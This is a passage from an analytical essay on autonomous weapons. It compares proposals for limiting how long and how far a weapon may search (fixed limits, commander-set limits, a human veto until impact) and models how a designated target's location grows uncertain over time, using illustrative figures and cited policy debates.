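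If the seeker locks on to the civilian lorry instead, the crew's designation clearly did not determine what the missile hit. But in both cases the missile lost one match and accepted another, and its data might look equally good either way. An investigator can judge afterwards whether the designation held by checking whether the missile hit the object the crew designated, but an engineer designing the missile has to work with the probability that it will confuse two objects.

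One solution is to end the designation whenever the missile loses its lock, so that it must break off or get a new designation from the crew. Armies would dislike this, since a driver could defeat the missile by parking under a tree. A less strict rule would let the missile resume if the break in tracking was short and no similar vehicle was close by. This may well be the best version of the view, but it brings back limits on time and area, applying them to the break in tracking instead of the whole flight.

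The view is harder to apply to groups. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone ten kilometres in any direction, so its possible locations cover about 314 square kilometres. Each tank is still the same object, but the formation that identified it as part of the group no longer exists. Tan thinks letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement. That seems right, unless a sensor tracked each tank as it left.

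### The same object in the wrong place

Critics can object that even a perfect lock may lead to a terrible strike, because an object's status or surroundings can make it wrong to attack. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who fires at what they believe is a legitimate enemy radar. The missile homes in without further supervision, and the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital. A better lock would not protect the people inside, because it would only make the missile more likely to hit the radar.

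A defender of the view can reply that this is a fault of judgement, not of selection. The pilot chose that radar, and the missile hit it. The pilot may have known too little about the building, or ignored what they knew, but neither mistake means that the missile chose the target. The definitions of autonomy concern only whether a person chose the object, not whether they should have.

The reply is good when the school was there all along, but less satisfying when the situation changes after launch. If the truck pulls up beside the bus at the fuel station 40 minutes after launch, the crew may have judged the situation at launch correctly. Their mistake, if they made one, was relying on that judgement for 40 minutes. The same could be true if the army had returned the truck to civilian use in the meantime. So elapsed time can matter even when nobody doubts the target's identity, because a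 judgement about whether to strike may go out of date while the weapon stays locked on.

Scharre and Horowitz recognise that people may have no view of the target just before impact, particularly with cruise missiles, which can fly for several hours. They write that in such cases people base the decision on what the target is and how likely civilian harm is at its location. They add that flights this long are more likely with weapons aimed at a place than with weapons that home on a target, because the target would probably have moved by then. Judging the location in advance makes sense for a bunker but is much harder for a truck with a missile locked on to it, because the missile will explode wherever the truck has gone, and the crew that fired it may never have looked at that place.

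## The view that commanders should set the limits case by case

Supporters of the third view think the officer who approves the strike on the ammunition truck should set the limits. That officer may have a map, an hour of video and a report that the village market is shut, and can choose the missile's flight time and search area accordingly. People who draft treaties will never see the road, the trees or the fuel station. IHL already requires judgements about each attack that nobody can make for a weapon that searches too long over too much ground, so supporters think a general ceiling would add little. They also think it could do harm. It might end a search of empty ocean that endangers nobody, or encourage a careless officer to use the whole permitted hour in a town.

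The United States has long argued for roughly this view. Its standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Tan notes in Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates.

In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons to the CCW's expert group. The articles mostly spell out how existing international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and they set no numerical limits on time or area.

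Türkiye stated a similar position in 2026, a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no standards beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the text to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Its examples were self-protection and navigation, which are less alarming than choosing what to strike, but it did not limit its statement to those functions. It also did not say how broad the parameters could be, or how long before a strike a person could authorise them.

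### Control spread across the targeting process

Some scholars reach a similar conclusion by arguing that human control extends beyond the last few minutes before a strike. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces exercise control through the whole process of choosing targets, estimating harm, picking weapons and planning missions. For example, a pilot who drops a bomb through cloud onto coordinates that other people have checked doesn't see the target and decides very little, but few people would conclude that the strike was out of human control.

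Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Moyes, makes a similar argument in *Magnifying human confusion* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2024). Roff says this control was always "a set of processes and rules", which operate before, during and after a war. It cannot mean physical control, because nobody has that over a weapon after releasing it, whether the weapon is a sling or a nuclear missile. Roff also thinks that "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate human judgment" amount to the same thing.

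Limits on time and space are still relevant. According to Roff, Moyes focused on individual attacks partly to confine weapons in time and space, for example with a geofence (a boundary in coordinates the weapon must not cross) or by limiting their size, weight and power. But for Roff the important question is how much a commander may delegate, and the piece doesn't answer it.

In the truck example, an analyst identifies the truck, a planner chooses a missile with a narrow seeker and an hour when the road is quiet, a lawyer checks the plan, and an officer sets the search area. Each step removes some of the objects the missile could hit by mistake. This is a good account of how armies keep weapons under control. It works very well for a bunker but less well for a truck, which can move, because planning does not update a sighting. If the plan relies on where the truck was 40 minutes ago, the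 latency is 40 minutes no matter how many people approved the plan.

People also have to exercise judgement in the process. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog that does not speak for the organisation, argues that people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Fast systems make this worse because they leave little time for deliberate reasoning. If software proposes the target, estimates the harm and recommends the weapon, several officers may approve the strike without anyone really examining it. Some American legislators seem to share the concern. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI used in planning,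 target development and choosing weapons.

### A time and area that fit the commander's intentions

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the most developed official version of the view. It requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what commanders and operators intend, and with other relevant constraints. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only a timeframe.

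Suppose the crew gives a missile 20 minutes and six kilometres of road in which to destroy the truck. If the truck turns off onto a farm track, the missile must not follow it beyond the area the crew intended. It has to break off or request further input from the crew, and if the enemy is jamming the link, it has to break off. This safeguard prevents weapons from exceeding the crew's limits, but the directive doesn't restrict how wide those limits can be. If the crew had intended six hours and the whole district, a missile that kept to those limits would also comply. Gallego, the senator who worries about a hasty revision, accurately describes weapons under the directive as "geographically delimited in use", though the phrase may suggest a firmer limit than the text contains.

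The directive relies on testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave this way. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, three officials must also verify before formal development that the design meets the time and area requirement. The checklist for the second approval, before fielding, does not repeat this check, but it does require tests under realistic conditions. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both approvals. The weapon would still have to meet the time and area requirement, but the three officials would not have to verify this.

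The directive does not apply to mines. Other rules cover them, but their exclusion is a notable gap in a policy on how long weapons may operate.

### The status of the directive in December 2026

The 2023 text still appears to be in force, since the update due in early September has not been reported. The order for that update, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. The order does not mention limits on time or area.

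The new text may not last long, because the memorandum also orders a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had already told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and would change more often than before, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Frequent revision suits people who think the limits should follow the technology and the circumstances. It also means the department can rewrite the time and area requirement without asking anyone outside the executive branch.

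Congress may remove some of that freedom. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require ways to intervene in or end an operation, records of how weapons select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate House bill that would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, except in missile defence. For its first five years, the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for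 a statutory minimum decision window, which would much more directly challenge the view that commanders should decide how much time is enough.

### Open sea and city streets

The main attraction of this view is that one standard can produce very different limits in different places. In the invented rates used earlier, unforeseen objects that would trigger a weapon appear 0.0001 times per square kilometre per hour at sea and 20 times in a market town. A commander who will accept a 1% chance of meeting such an object could search 500 square kilometres of sea for about 12 minutes, or half a square kilometre of the town for less than four seconds, which in practice rules out the town. A single maximum duration set by treaty would be far too strict for the sea or far too loose for the town.

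Suppose a second commander will accept a 30% chance. That commander could search the same patch of sea for about seven hours and the same part of the town for about two minutes. Both commanders have adapted their limits to the place, and both weapons stop when their commanders intended. Someone who thinks the second commander is reckless can't use the time and area requirement to show it. They have to appeal to something outside the commander's intentions, such as IHL's ban on excessive civilian harm, but IHL doesn't set a percentage either.

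IHL still rules out the worst choices. Lawyers can ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information, and no reasonable commander would let a missile search for lorries over a crowded town for an afternoon. This test is harder to apply to less extreme choices, where reasonable officers disagree and each can cite the circumstances to justify a different limit.

Other people also can't observe an intention. If a missile hits a farmer's lorry after searching for an hour, the commander can say that he planned for an hour, and without a written order an investigator may have trouble disproving it. Even inspecting the weapon may not help much. Tan describes the Altius, a family of American drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. That restriction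 seems to depend partly on operating procedure, so an outsider could examine the drone without learning how much its users will let it do alone.

### Reviews, training and responsibility

Supporters of this view can reply that commanders don't act alone. Lawyers review the weapon, instructors teach people what it can't do, and commanders answer for the result.

Legal review helps most when someone wants to use a weapon in a new setting. Under the directive, lawyers must review a weapon before it enters service, and an autonomous weapon that has been through the senior process needs fresh approval if a modified version is intended for a substantially different environment or set of targets. Commanders must also use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. An officer should therefore not be able to use a weapon approved for attacking ships in the open ocean against lorries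 in a town, which is a kind of limit that the officer doesn't set.

However, this kind of review can't determine how long a particular search should last. Roff explains that legal reviewers assess whether the weapon can be used in accordance with IHL, which is a much less specific question than whether a particular mission is sensible. The duty to conduct reviews also varies by state. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, but neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party. The United States conducts reviews under its own policy, and Türkiye told the CCW group that each state should conduct them according to its own obligations.

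Outsiders learn little about the American reviews. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior process. Four years later the department would not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some of this secrecy has good military reasons, but it prevents the public from judging whether the reviewers ever reject a limit as too loose. The directive also binds only the Pentagon, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA.

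Training should make commanders better at setting limits. The directive requires the services to teach commanders and operators how a weapon's autonomy works in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This training depends on good tests, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office responsible for operational testing by two-thirds.

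Responsibility is the most important part of the reply, because commanders who expect to answer for a bad strike have a reason to keep the limits tight. But people usually hold someone responsible only for what that person could reasonably have foreseen, so a commander who set very wide limits may be able to say that nobody could have predicted the strike on the lorry. The commander was probably at fault for setting such wide limits, but someone would have to judge that they were too wide, and the standard for that judgment is still missing.

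### Recording the limits beforehand

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that people write an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous system, setting out what it may do in future circumstances. This would at least make a commander's intentions visible. The directive is meant to keep people responsible for systems that act too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise properly. For example, a system that counters missiles or cyberattacks may act before a person can think, while an underwater vehicle may cross empty ocean for weeks, which will bore the person watching it.

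Devitt models the proposal on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides what treatment they would want if they became unable to choose. In both cases, people deliberate carefully in advance and their decision applies later. Officers would first work with the system in trials, exercises and simulations. They could slow down a simulated missile defence to examine each decision, or speed up weeks of simulated patrolling so that the important events came close together. People with the proper authority would then choose the permitted actions, with expert advice and without time pressure.

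In the truck example, an advance control directive might permit one strike on a military truck, on a named stretch of road, between 14:00 and 14:20. It could forbid any strike within 300 metres of the fuel station and require the missile to break off if it loses its lock near another truck. Recording these limits lets other people check them. An investigator with access to the document would know that something had gone wrong if the missile searched until 15:00, and a superior could challenge a six-hour window before launch.

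The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient's directive mostly concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's affects the drivers on the road, who have not agreed to it. Patients also write in ordinary language and rely on doctors to interpret their wishes when something unexpected happens. A missile can apply the 300-metre rule, but it may not apply the same caution to a bus queue outside the boundary. In both cases, a decision can go out of date. Devitt offers a method for drafting such documents but does not specify operational limits, so two commanders could follow it conscientiously and set limits of 20 minutes and six hours for the same road.

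## The view that a person must be able to withdraw the choice until impact

Limits written before launch can only cover situations their author thought of. A bus queue, for example, may form just outside the boundary. Supporters of this view don't think better drafting will solve this, so they want a person to keep watching, who may notice the queue even if nobody planned for it.

They can also argue from what a designation is. When the crew marks the truck, it isn't deciding to destroy that truck whatever happens. It is deciding to destroy a truck full of ammunition on a country road with nobody close by. If a bus pulls up alongside, the crew would probably no longer make that choice, and a missile that nobody can stop would be carrying out a decision that nobody still holds. So the designation stays meaningful only while someone can see the target and call off the attack. (IHL has a related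 duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.)

Taken literally, this demand rules out many ordinary weapons. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but few people would deny that its crew decided to fire it. Scharre and Horowitz's complaint about banning the catapult therefore seems fair. A supporter could answer that most shells land so soon that their crews have little time to change their minds. That is reasonable, but it makes the need for a veto depend on flight time, so elapsed time matters on this view too.

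### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, bases the case for human control partly on psychology. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. Automatic thinking is fine for riding a bicycle, but it suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. For example, someone who sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck may quickly mistake the rakes for rifles. Deliberation could correct the mistake, but it is easily disrupted by stress and time pressure.

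Sharkey sorts the ways of controlling a weapon into five levels, from the most human control to the least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists possible targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program chooses a target, and a person has to approve it.
4. A program chooses a target, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program chooses a target and attacks with no human involvement.

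Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person has time to think about each option, though people may be tempted to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list. Sharkey rejects level 3 because people tend to trust the computer. In an experiment by M. L. Cummings on software for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, operators who approved the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

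Sharkey also rejects level 4, in which a person can veto an attack. Sharkey argues that letting the attack go ahead unless somebody objects undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, and that a short deadline leaves no room for doubt. Sharkey's example is the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

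Sharkey's five conditions for meaningful control include "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". The others are full awareness of the target area when the attack starts, the ability to notice and react to later changes, active thought about the attack, and enough time to deliberate. Sharkey wants the veto to add to a person's own choice of target, not replace it. A crew that chose a truck as its target has already studied it, so in the last seconds the crew only has to check whether anything has changed. If software has just picked out the truck, a person must judge the whole attack in the same few seconds.

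### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

The international lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini turn Sharkey's scale into a treaty proposal in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They start from three roles that they think people must always keep.

The person is a "fail-safe actor" who stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. This role would matter even if weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because machines make different mistakes. Testers have fooled image-recognition systems into classifying school buses as ostriches, an error that any soldier would catch. The person is also an "accountability attractor", whom a court can hold criminally responsible, and a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and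 property.

Time matters particularly for accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini use Johannes Himmelreich's account of control, on which a commander controls an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without the order. The commander therefore needs to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. That confidence is hard to justify for a Harpy, because an enemy could move a radar next to a school during the hours the weapon is in the air. If the Harpy then struck the radar, the commander could plausibly claim reduced responsibility, or none.

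A working veto would weaken that excuse, since an operator who watched the radar arrive at the school and did nothing would bear serious responsibility. But if the operator had only two seconds to use the veto, its only effect might be to make the operator a convenient person to blame.

By default, the model requires level 1 or 2 for every weapon. States could allow looser control only through internationally agreed exceptions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would write as if-then rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the required level of control. They suggest level 3 for planned attacks on known targets, where a person only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also consider it for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in deserts or on the high seas, if no civilians are there. Level 4 might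 be enough for systems that only defend against incoming objects such as rockets. The ability to loiter, swarming and learned decision-making all count in favour of stricter control.

Level 5 is unacceptable unless the space and time in which the weapon operates are "so severely circumscribed" that its targeting decisions can reliably be traced to people. Here the model relies directly on the kind of limits that the first view is based on. It includes no figures, but the British Brimstone missile gives some idea of how tight the limits would have to be. In one mode, Brimstone searches for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator has drawn. It can't loiter, so the operator must already believe the box contains targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because the missile still seems to choose the target. An earlier Brimstone that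 worked only in this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

Sharkey requires that the choice of target stay revocable until impact. Amoroso and Tamburrini mostly care about who makes the choice, and their model is less strict about what happens after launch. It puts most missiles that lock on to a preselected target at level 1, even though the people who fire them may be unable to call them back. Sharkey's conditions would exclude such a missile unless someone could abort the attack.

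### Thirty seconds from impact

To call off a missile in flight, the crew needs a live picture, a working link, enough time to react and a missile that can still turn away. If the target is a truck, the picture has to include its surroundings, because a close-up won't show an approaching bus. If software is guiding the attack, the crew must also be able to follow what it is doing. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, would require weapons to give operators information they can understand and to explain why the weapon is about to act as it is.

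Suppose a missile is flying at 200 metres per second and is 30 seconds from the truck, so it has six kilometres to go. A drone overhead is sending the crew video. At that moment a bus pulls in beside the truck. To move its point of impact sideways by a distance $d$ with a constant sideways acceleration $a$, the missile needs a time of $\sqrt{2d/a}$. For 100 metres at 10 metres per second squared, that is about 4.5 seconds, or five with a small margin. The other figures in this budget are assumptions too:

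| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the bus reaches the crew | 1 s | 29 s |
| The crew notices the bus and recognises what it is | 5 s | 24 s |
| The crew decides to abort | 6 s | 18 s |
| The command reaches the missile | 1 s | 17 s |
| The missile turns away | 5 s | 12 s |

The crew succeeds with 12 seconds to spare. But the whole process takes 18 seconds, so the crew can't save a bus that arrives less than 18 seconds before impact. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in that time. Even with a perfect link, nobody can withdraw the choice right up to impact. The veto cuts the latency from 40 minutes to about 18 seconds, but the crew still has to predict what will happen on the last 250 metres of road.

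Without the drone, the crew has much less time. If it relies on the missile's own camera and can't make out a bus until the missile is three kilometres away, it has only 15 seconds for a process that takes 18. The crew would have a video feed and an abort button, but it couldn't abort in time in response to anything the camera revealed. A slower weapon, flying at 40 metres per second, would give the crew 75 seconds over the same distance.

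Faster electronics wouldn't help as much, since the link accounts for only two of the 18 seconds. The crew could save more time by deciding faster, but Sharkey's worry about hurried decisions would then apply. The crew also needs somewhere safe to send the missile, because diverting it from a bus into a farmhouse could still kill civilians.

### The argument over capacity

States argued about this kind of control in the CCW group's final session. Ireland wanted the report to require that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Singapore called this impossible to put into practice. Its delegate cited air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. Israel also had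 "serious concerns" about the Irish wording and argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and mission planning, without supervising the weapon continuously.

Norway replied that the wording did not demand constant direct control. Norway read it to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If care were enough, a diligent commander would meet the requirement whatever the weapon could do. Pakistan's argument seems stronger, since a commander can be very careful about launching a missile that nobody can stop.

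Norway's reading is milder than the fourth view, but it may require more monitoring than its delegate suggested. Norway also pointed out that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, and someone who isn't watching may not know that they have changed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November review conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so the wording could come up again.

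Singapore is right about air defence, and Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some defensive systems may have to react faster than people can follow. They suggest special rules for these systems, such as requiring displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. A supervisor who can't stop a particular shot may still be able to switch the system off before the next one. But civilians' protection from the first shot depends on what people decided beforehand about where to put the system and what it may shoot at.

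### When the link fails

The main objection to the fourth view is that an enemy can jam the link. Armies have good reason to put jammers near what they most want to protect, so the crew may well lose contact towards the end of the flight, when the truck is approaching the village and the veto matters most. Some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack without a link. A critic can add that even a working veto may be a formality. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that supervising ever faster weapons could leave only "the illusion" of control, and that people trust a machine even more readily when their only role is to override it.

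One reply is to make the missile abort unless the crew keeps confirming the attack. This deals with part of Sharkey's complaint about level 4, because the attack no longer goes ahead when nobody responds. It is also expensive, because if jamming cut off four missiles in ten, the crew would have to fire five for every three that stayed in contact. The enemy would also have a strong reason to buy more jammers. Regular confirmation does not prove that anyone is thinking, since an operator can hold down a button out of habit.

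Links also drop for harmless reasons, such as a hill between the missile and its operator, so designers would probably include a short timeout that lets the missile continue for a few seconds before it aborts.

The other reply is to allow a short period of flight without a link. The crew would control the missile for most of the way and let it finish alone. Norway suggested something similar for weapons that strike several times, which someone would have to authorise again after a set number of engagements. This approach loses fewer strikes to jamming than aborting as soon as the link is lost, but somebody has to decide how long the weapon may continue alone.

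Suppose the crew loses contact with the missile when the truck is 700 metres from the village and travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The truck will reach the village in about 50 seconds. If the missile is 40 seconds from impact, the crew might reasonably want it to continue, provided that the road before the village is empty. If the missile is 60 seconds from impact, it should break off. The crew can't send either instruction after losing contact, so it has to set the rule beforehand, using what it knows about the road, the traffic and the truck's speed. People who hold the first view would set a limit in much the same way.

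The first view partly overlaps with the fourth, since the ICRC wants a supervisor who can switch the weapon off wherever feasible. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the draft that states were debating on 1 September combined the two approaches in one paragraph, which listed both the ability to deactivate a weapon and restrictions on time, space and the number of engagements.

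The views differ even when the communications link works. A loitering weapon might search for three hours and give its operator a minute to veto each strike. Someone who asks only for a workable veto could accept this, but Sharkey would not, because a program picks the targets. The ICRC would still want to limit the three hours. That would be reasonable even if the link never failed, because an operator who has watched a screen for that long is more likely to miss a reason to veto, such as a bus near the target.

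## How quickly a designated location goes stale

A missile that loses its link on the way to a truck has to rely on the last position it received. How long that position stays useful depends on what the crew knows about the truck's movement and how many similar vehicles are nearby.

### How the error grows

Suppose the crew knows the truck's position to within $r_0$ metres when it last looks, and knows nothing about its later movement except its top speed, $v$. After $t$ seconds the truck must be inside a circle of radius

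$$r = r_0 + vt.$$

The area of the circle is $\pi r^2$, so it soon grows roughly with the square of the time. Submarine hunters call this the farthest-on circle. *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2001) applies it to a submarine that has revealed its position by attacking a ship. The paper notes that a mobile missile launcher poses the same problem on land, since a launch shows where the vehicle was. The paper's typical submarine can travel at 15 knots for about 2.3 hours before its battery runs out. It could be anywhere within about 700 square nautical miles after one hour and 2,800 after two, while the searching aircraft covers only 200 square nautical miles an hour. Executives at Metron, which offers a competing method, told the defence association AFCEA that navies still use the circle, though within hours it becomes "basically impossible to search".

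Crews usually know more than a top speed. If they watch the truck for a while, they can estimate its speed and heading and send the missile to where the truck should be by then. The typical error is then

$$s(t) = \sqrt{s_0^2 + s_v^2t^2},$$

where $s_0$ is the error in the starting position and $s_v$ the error in the estimated velocity. The two errors are independent, so they partly offset each other on average, which is why their squares add. After a while the velocity error dominates, and $s$ grows by about $s_v$ metres every second.

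*Sensor to Shooter Timeline Equation* (Cannon, 2004), a briefing from the US Army's tactical missile office, adds a term for the missile's own accuracy to this formula. In its example, an observer measures a moving vehicle's position to within 10 metres and its velocity to within 1.2 metres per second. A missile with a delivery error of 10 metres arrives 280 seconds later. The total error is 336 metres, compared with 14 metres for a stationary target.

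This works only if the truck keeps the same speed and direction. Cannon warns that the error increases if the target's velocity changes before impact. If the truck, driving at 15 metres per second, stopped just after the observer measured its speed, the missile would aim at a point 4.2 kilometres further down the road.

A truck that keeps turning at random may partly undo its progress with each turn. Its movement resembles a random walk, in which the variance of the position grows in proportion to time and the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. *A Mathematical Model for Calculating Detection Probability of a Diffusion Target* (Sislioglu, 1984) shows that if a target moves at constant speed $V$ and changes course at random $\lambda$ times per second on average, the variance of its position along each axis approaches $(V^2/\lambda)t$ after many turns.

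A truck that drives at 15 metres per second and turns about once a minute is typically (root-mean-square) 3.8 kilometres from its start after ten minutes and 7.9 kilometres after forty. If it drove straight, it would cover 9 and 36 kilometres. Sislioglu points out that the random-walk approximation always overestimates the distance, and it is inaccurate for the first few turns. After one minute it gives a typical distance of about 1,270 metres, although the truck can't have driven more than 900.

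The velocity formula therefore fits a truck driving steadily along a road. A parked truck's recorded position stays accurate to within a few metres until someone drives the truck away, after which it is wrong by however far the truck has moved.

An evading truck is harder to classify. *Probability Density of a Moving Particle* works out where a randomly turning target is likely to be, and applies this to a target trying to escape an unseen enemy. But a driver who knows someone has just spotted the truck may do better to leave in a straight line. The random walk suits a driver who keeps dodging, and the farthest-on circle is safer when nobody knows what the driver will do. Mesic and Hamilton (2004), in a brief for the think tank RAND, similarly point out that the success of attacks on fleeting targets often depends on the adversary's decisions.

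### The chance that the truck is alone

A missile can still hit its target despite a large location error, because its seeker can search for the target. The seeker on Cannon's missile could scan a patch of ground more than 900 metres wide, enough to make up for an error of 336 metres. But a patch that size may contain other vehicles.

Suppose other vehicles are scattered at random, with an average of $D$ per square kilometre. Divide an area $A$ into $n$ tiny cells. Each cell is empty with probability of about $1 - DA/n$, so the chance that they are all empty is $(1 - DA/n)^n$. As the cells shrink, this approaches

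$$P = e^{-DA}.$$

Hohzaki and Washburn apply the same reasoning to the chance that a search finds nothing, and report that the underlying model was accurate in at least one experiment.

In this illustration, the crew knows the truck's position to within 10 metres, the truck can travel at 15 metres per second, and there are two other vehicles per square kilometre, as in quiet countryside. After 60 seconds, the truck could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 910 metres and an area of 2.6 square kilometres. The chance that it is the only vehicle in that circle is about 0.5%. For a 95% chance, the radius can't exceed about 90 metres, and the truck could reach the edge of that smaller circle in about five seconds.

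If the crew can predict the truck's movement to within 1 metre per second, the same 90 metres mean that the location goes stale after about 80 seconds. At sea, with 0.005 other ships per square kilometre, a warship's location goes stale after about two minutes, even if the crew knows only that its top speed is 15.4 metres per second (30 knots).

| Target | Unknown motion | Others per km² | Chance of being alone after 60 s | Time until chance falls to 95% |
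|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, only top speed known | 15 m/s | 2 | 0.5% | 5 s |
| Truck, movement well predicted | 1 m/s | 2 | 97% | 80 s |
| Ship, only top speed known | 15.4 m/s | 0.005 | 99% | 2 min |
| Ship, movement well predicted | 1 m/s | 0.005 | almost 100% | 30 min |

The ship has 400 times fewer neighbours than the truck, but its designated location stays usable only about 22 times as long. Area grows with the square of the radius, so cutting the density by a factor of 400 makes the permissible radius only 20 times as large. Predicting the movement better has a more direct effect, because halving the unknown speed doubles the time.

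The 80-second figure applies if the truck's unknown motion never exceeds 1 metre per second. If 1 metre per second is instead the standard deviation in each direction, the chance that a 90-metre circle still contains the truck falls below 95% after about 35 seconds.

In another respect the calculation is too strict. A seeker that starts at the predicted position, searches outwards and accepts the first match will go wrong only if another vehicle is closer to that position than the truck is. If the truck's position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ in each direction, the chance that the truck is the closest vehicle is

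$$\frac{1}{1 + 2\pi Ds^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 1 metre per second in the velocity, the chance after a minute is about 96%. With Cannon's error of 336 metres, read as a standard deviation, it is about 41%. So a missile could arrive well within its own search range and still be more likely than not to meet another vehicle first. (Cannon's missile can avoid this if an observer is marking the vehicle with a laser. A version that uses infrared and radar instead homes on whichever object looks most like the target.)

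Merchant ships' positions are much easier to predict, because the ships mostly hold a steady course to save fuel. Millefiori, Braca and Horn (2019) compared two ways of predicting them in *Pattern of life model parameterization for exploitation in Command and Control systems*. In a standard tracking model, random changes in velocity accumulate without limit, so the variance of the predicted position grows with the cube of time. They instead assumed that a ship tends to return to its usual velocity, so the variance grows only in proportion to time, as in a random walk around a planned route.

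They tested this on selected tracks off Canada. Even after 72 hours, long enough for one of the ships to cover about 2,400 kilometres, the region of uncertainty was only around 10 to 20 kilometres in size. They fitted the model to the same thinned-out tracks they then used it to predict, so the test probably overstates its accuracy.

In another test, off Madagascar, they tried to match a ship's last radio report with a satellite image taken about nine hours later. The standard model's region of uncertainty was larger than the image, while their model's region contained a single ship.

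This is impressive, but it may not be good enough for a missile. If there are 0.005 other ships per square kilometre, a ship has about a 67% chance of being alone in a circle 10 kilometres wide, and about a 21% chance in one 20 kilometres wide. Millefiori and colleagues wanted to direct further reconnaissance, for which a few extra ships in the search area do little harm. Their basic model also assumes that a ship doesn't manoeuvre, but a warship under threat almost certainly would.

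### Roads, convoys and better sensors

The formula $e^{-DA}$ leaves out several things that matter on land, most obviously that trucks drive on roads. Suppose there is one kilometre of road for every square kilometre of country, and all the vehicles are on it, at two per kilometre. After 60 seconds the truck may be anywhere on a stretch of 1,820 metres, and the chance that it is the only vehicle there is 2.6%. That is slightly higher than the 0.5% for open country, because the truck can't go into the fields.

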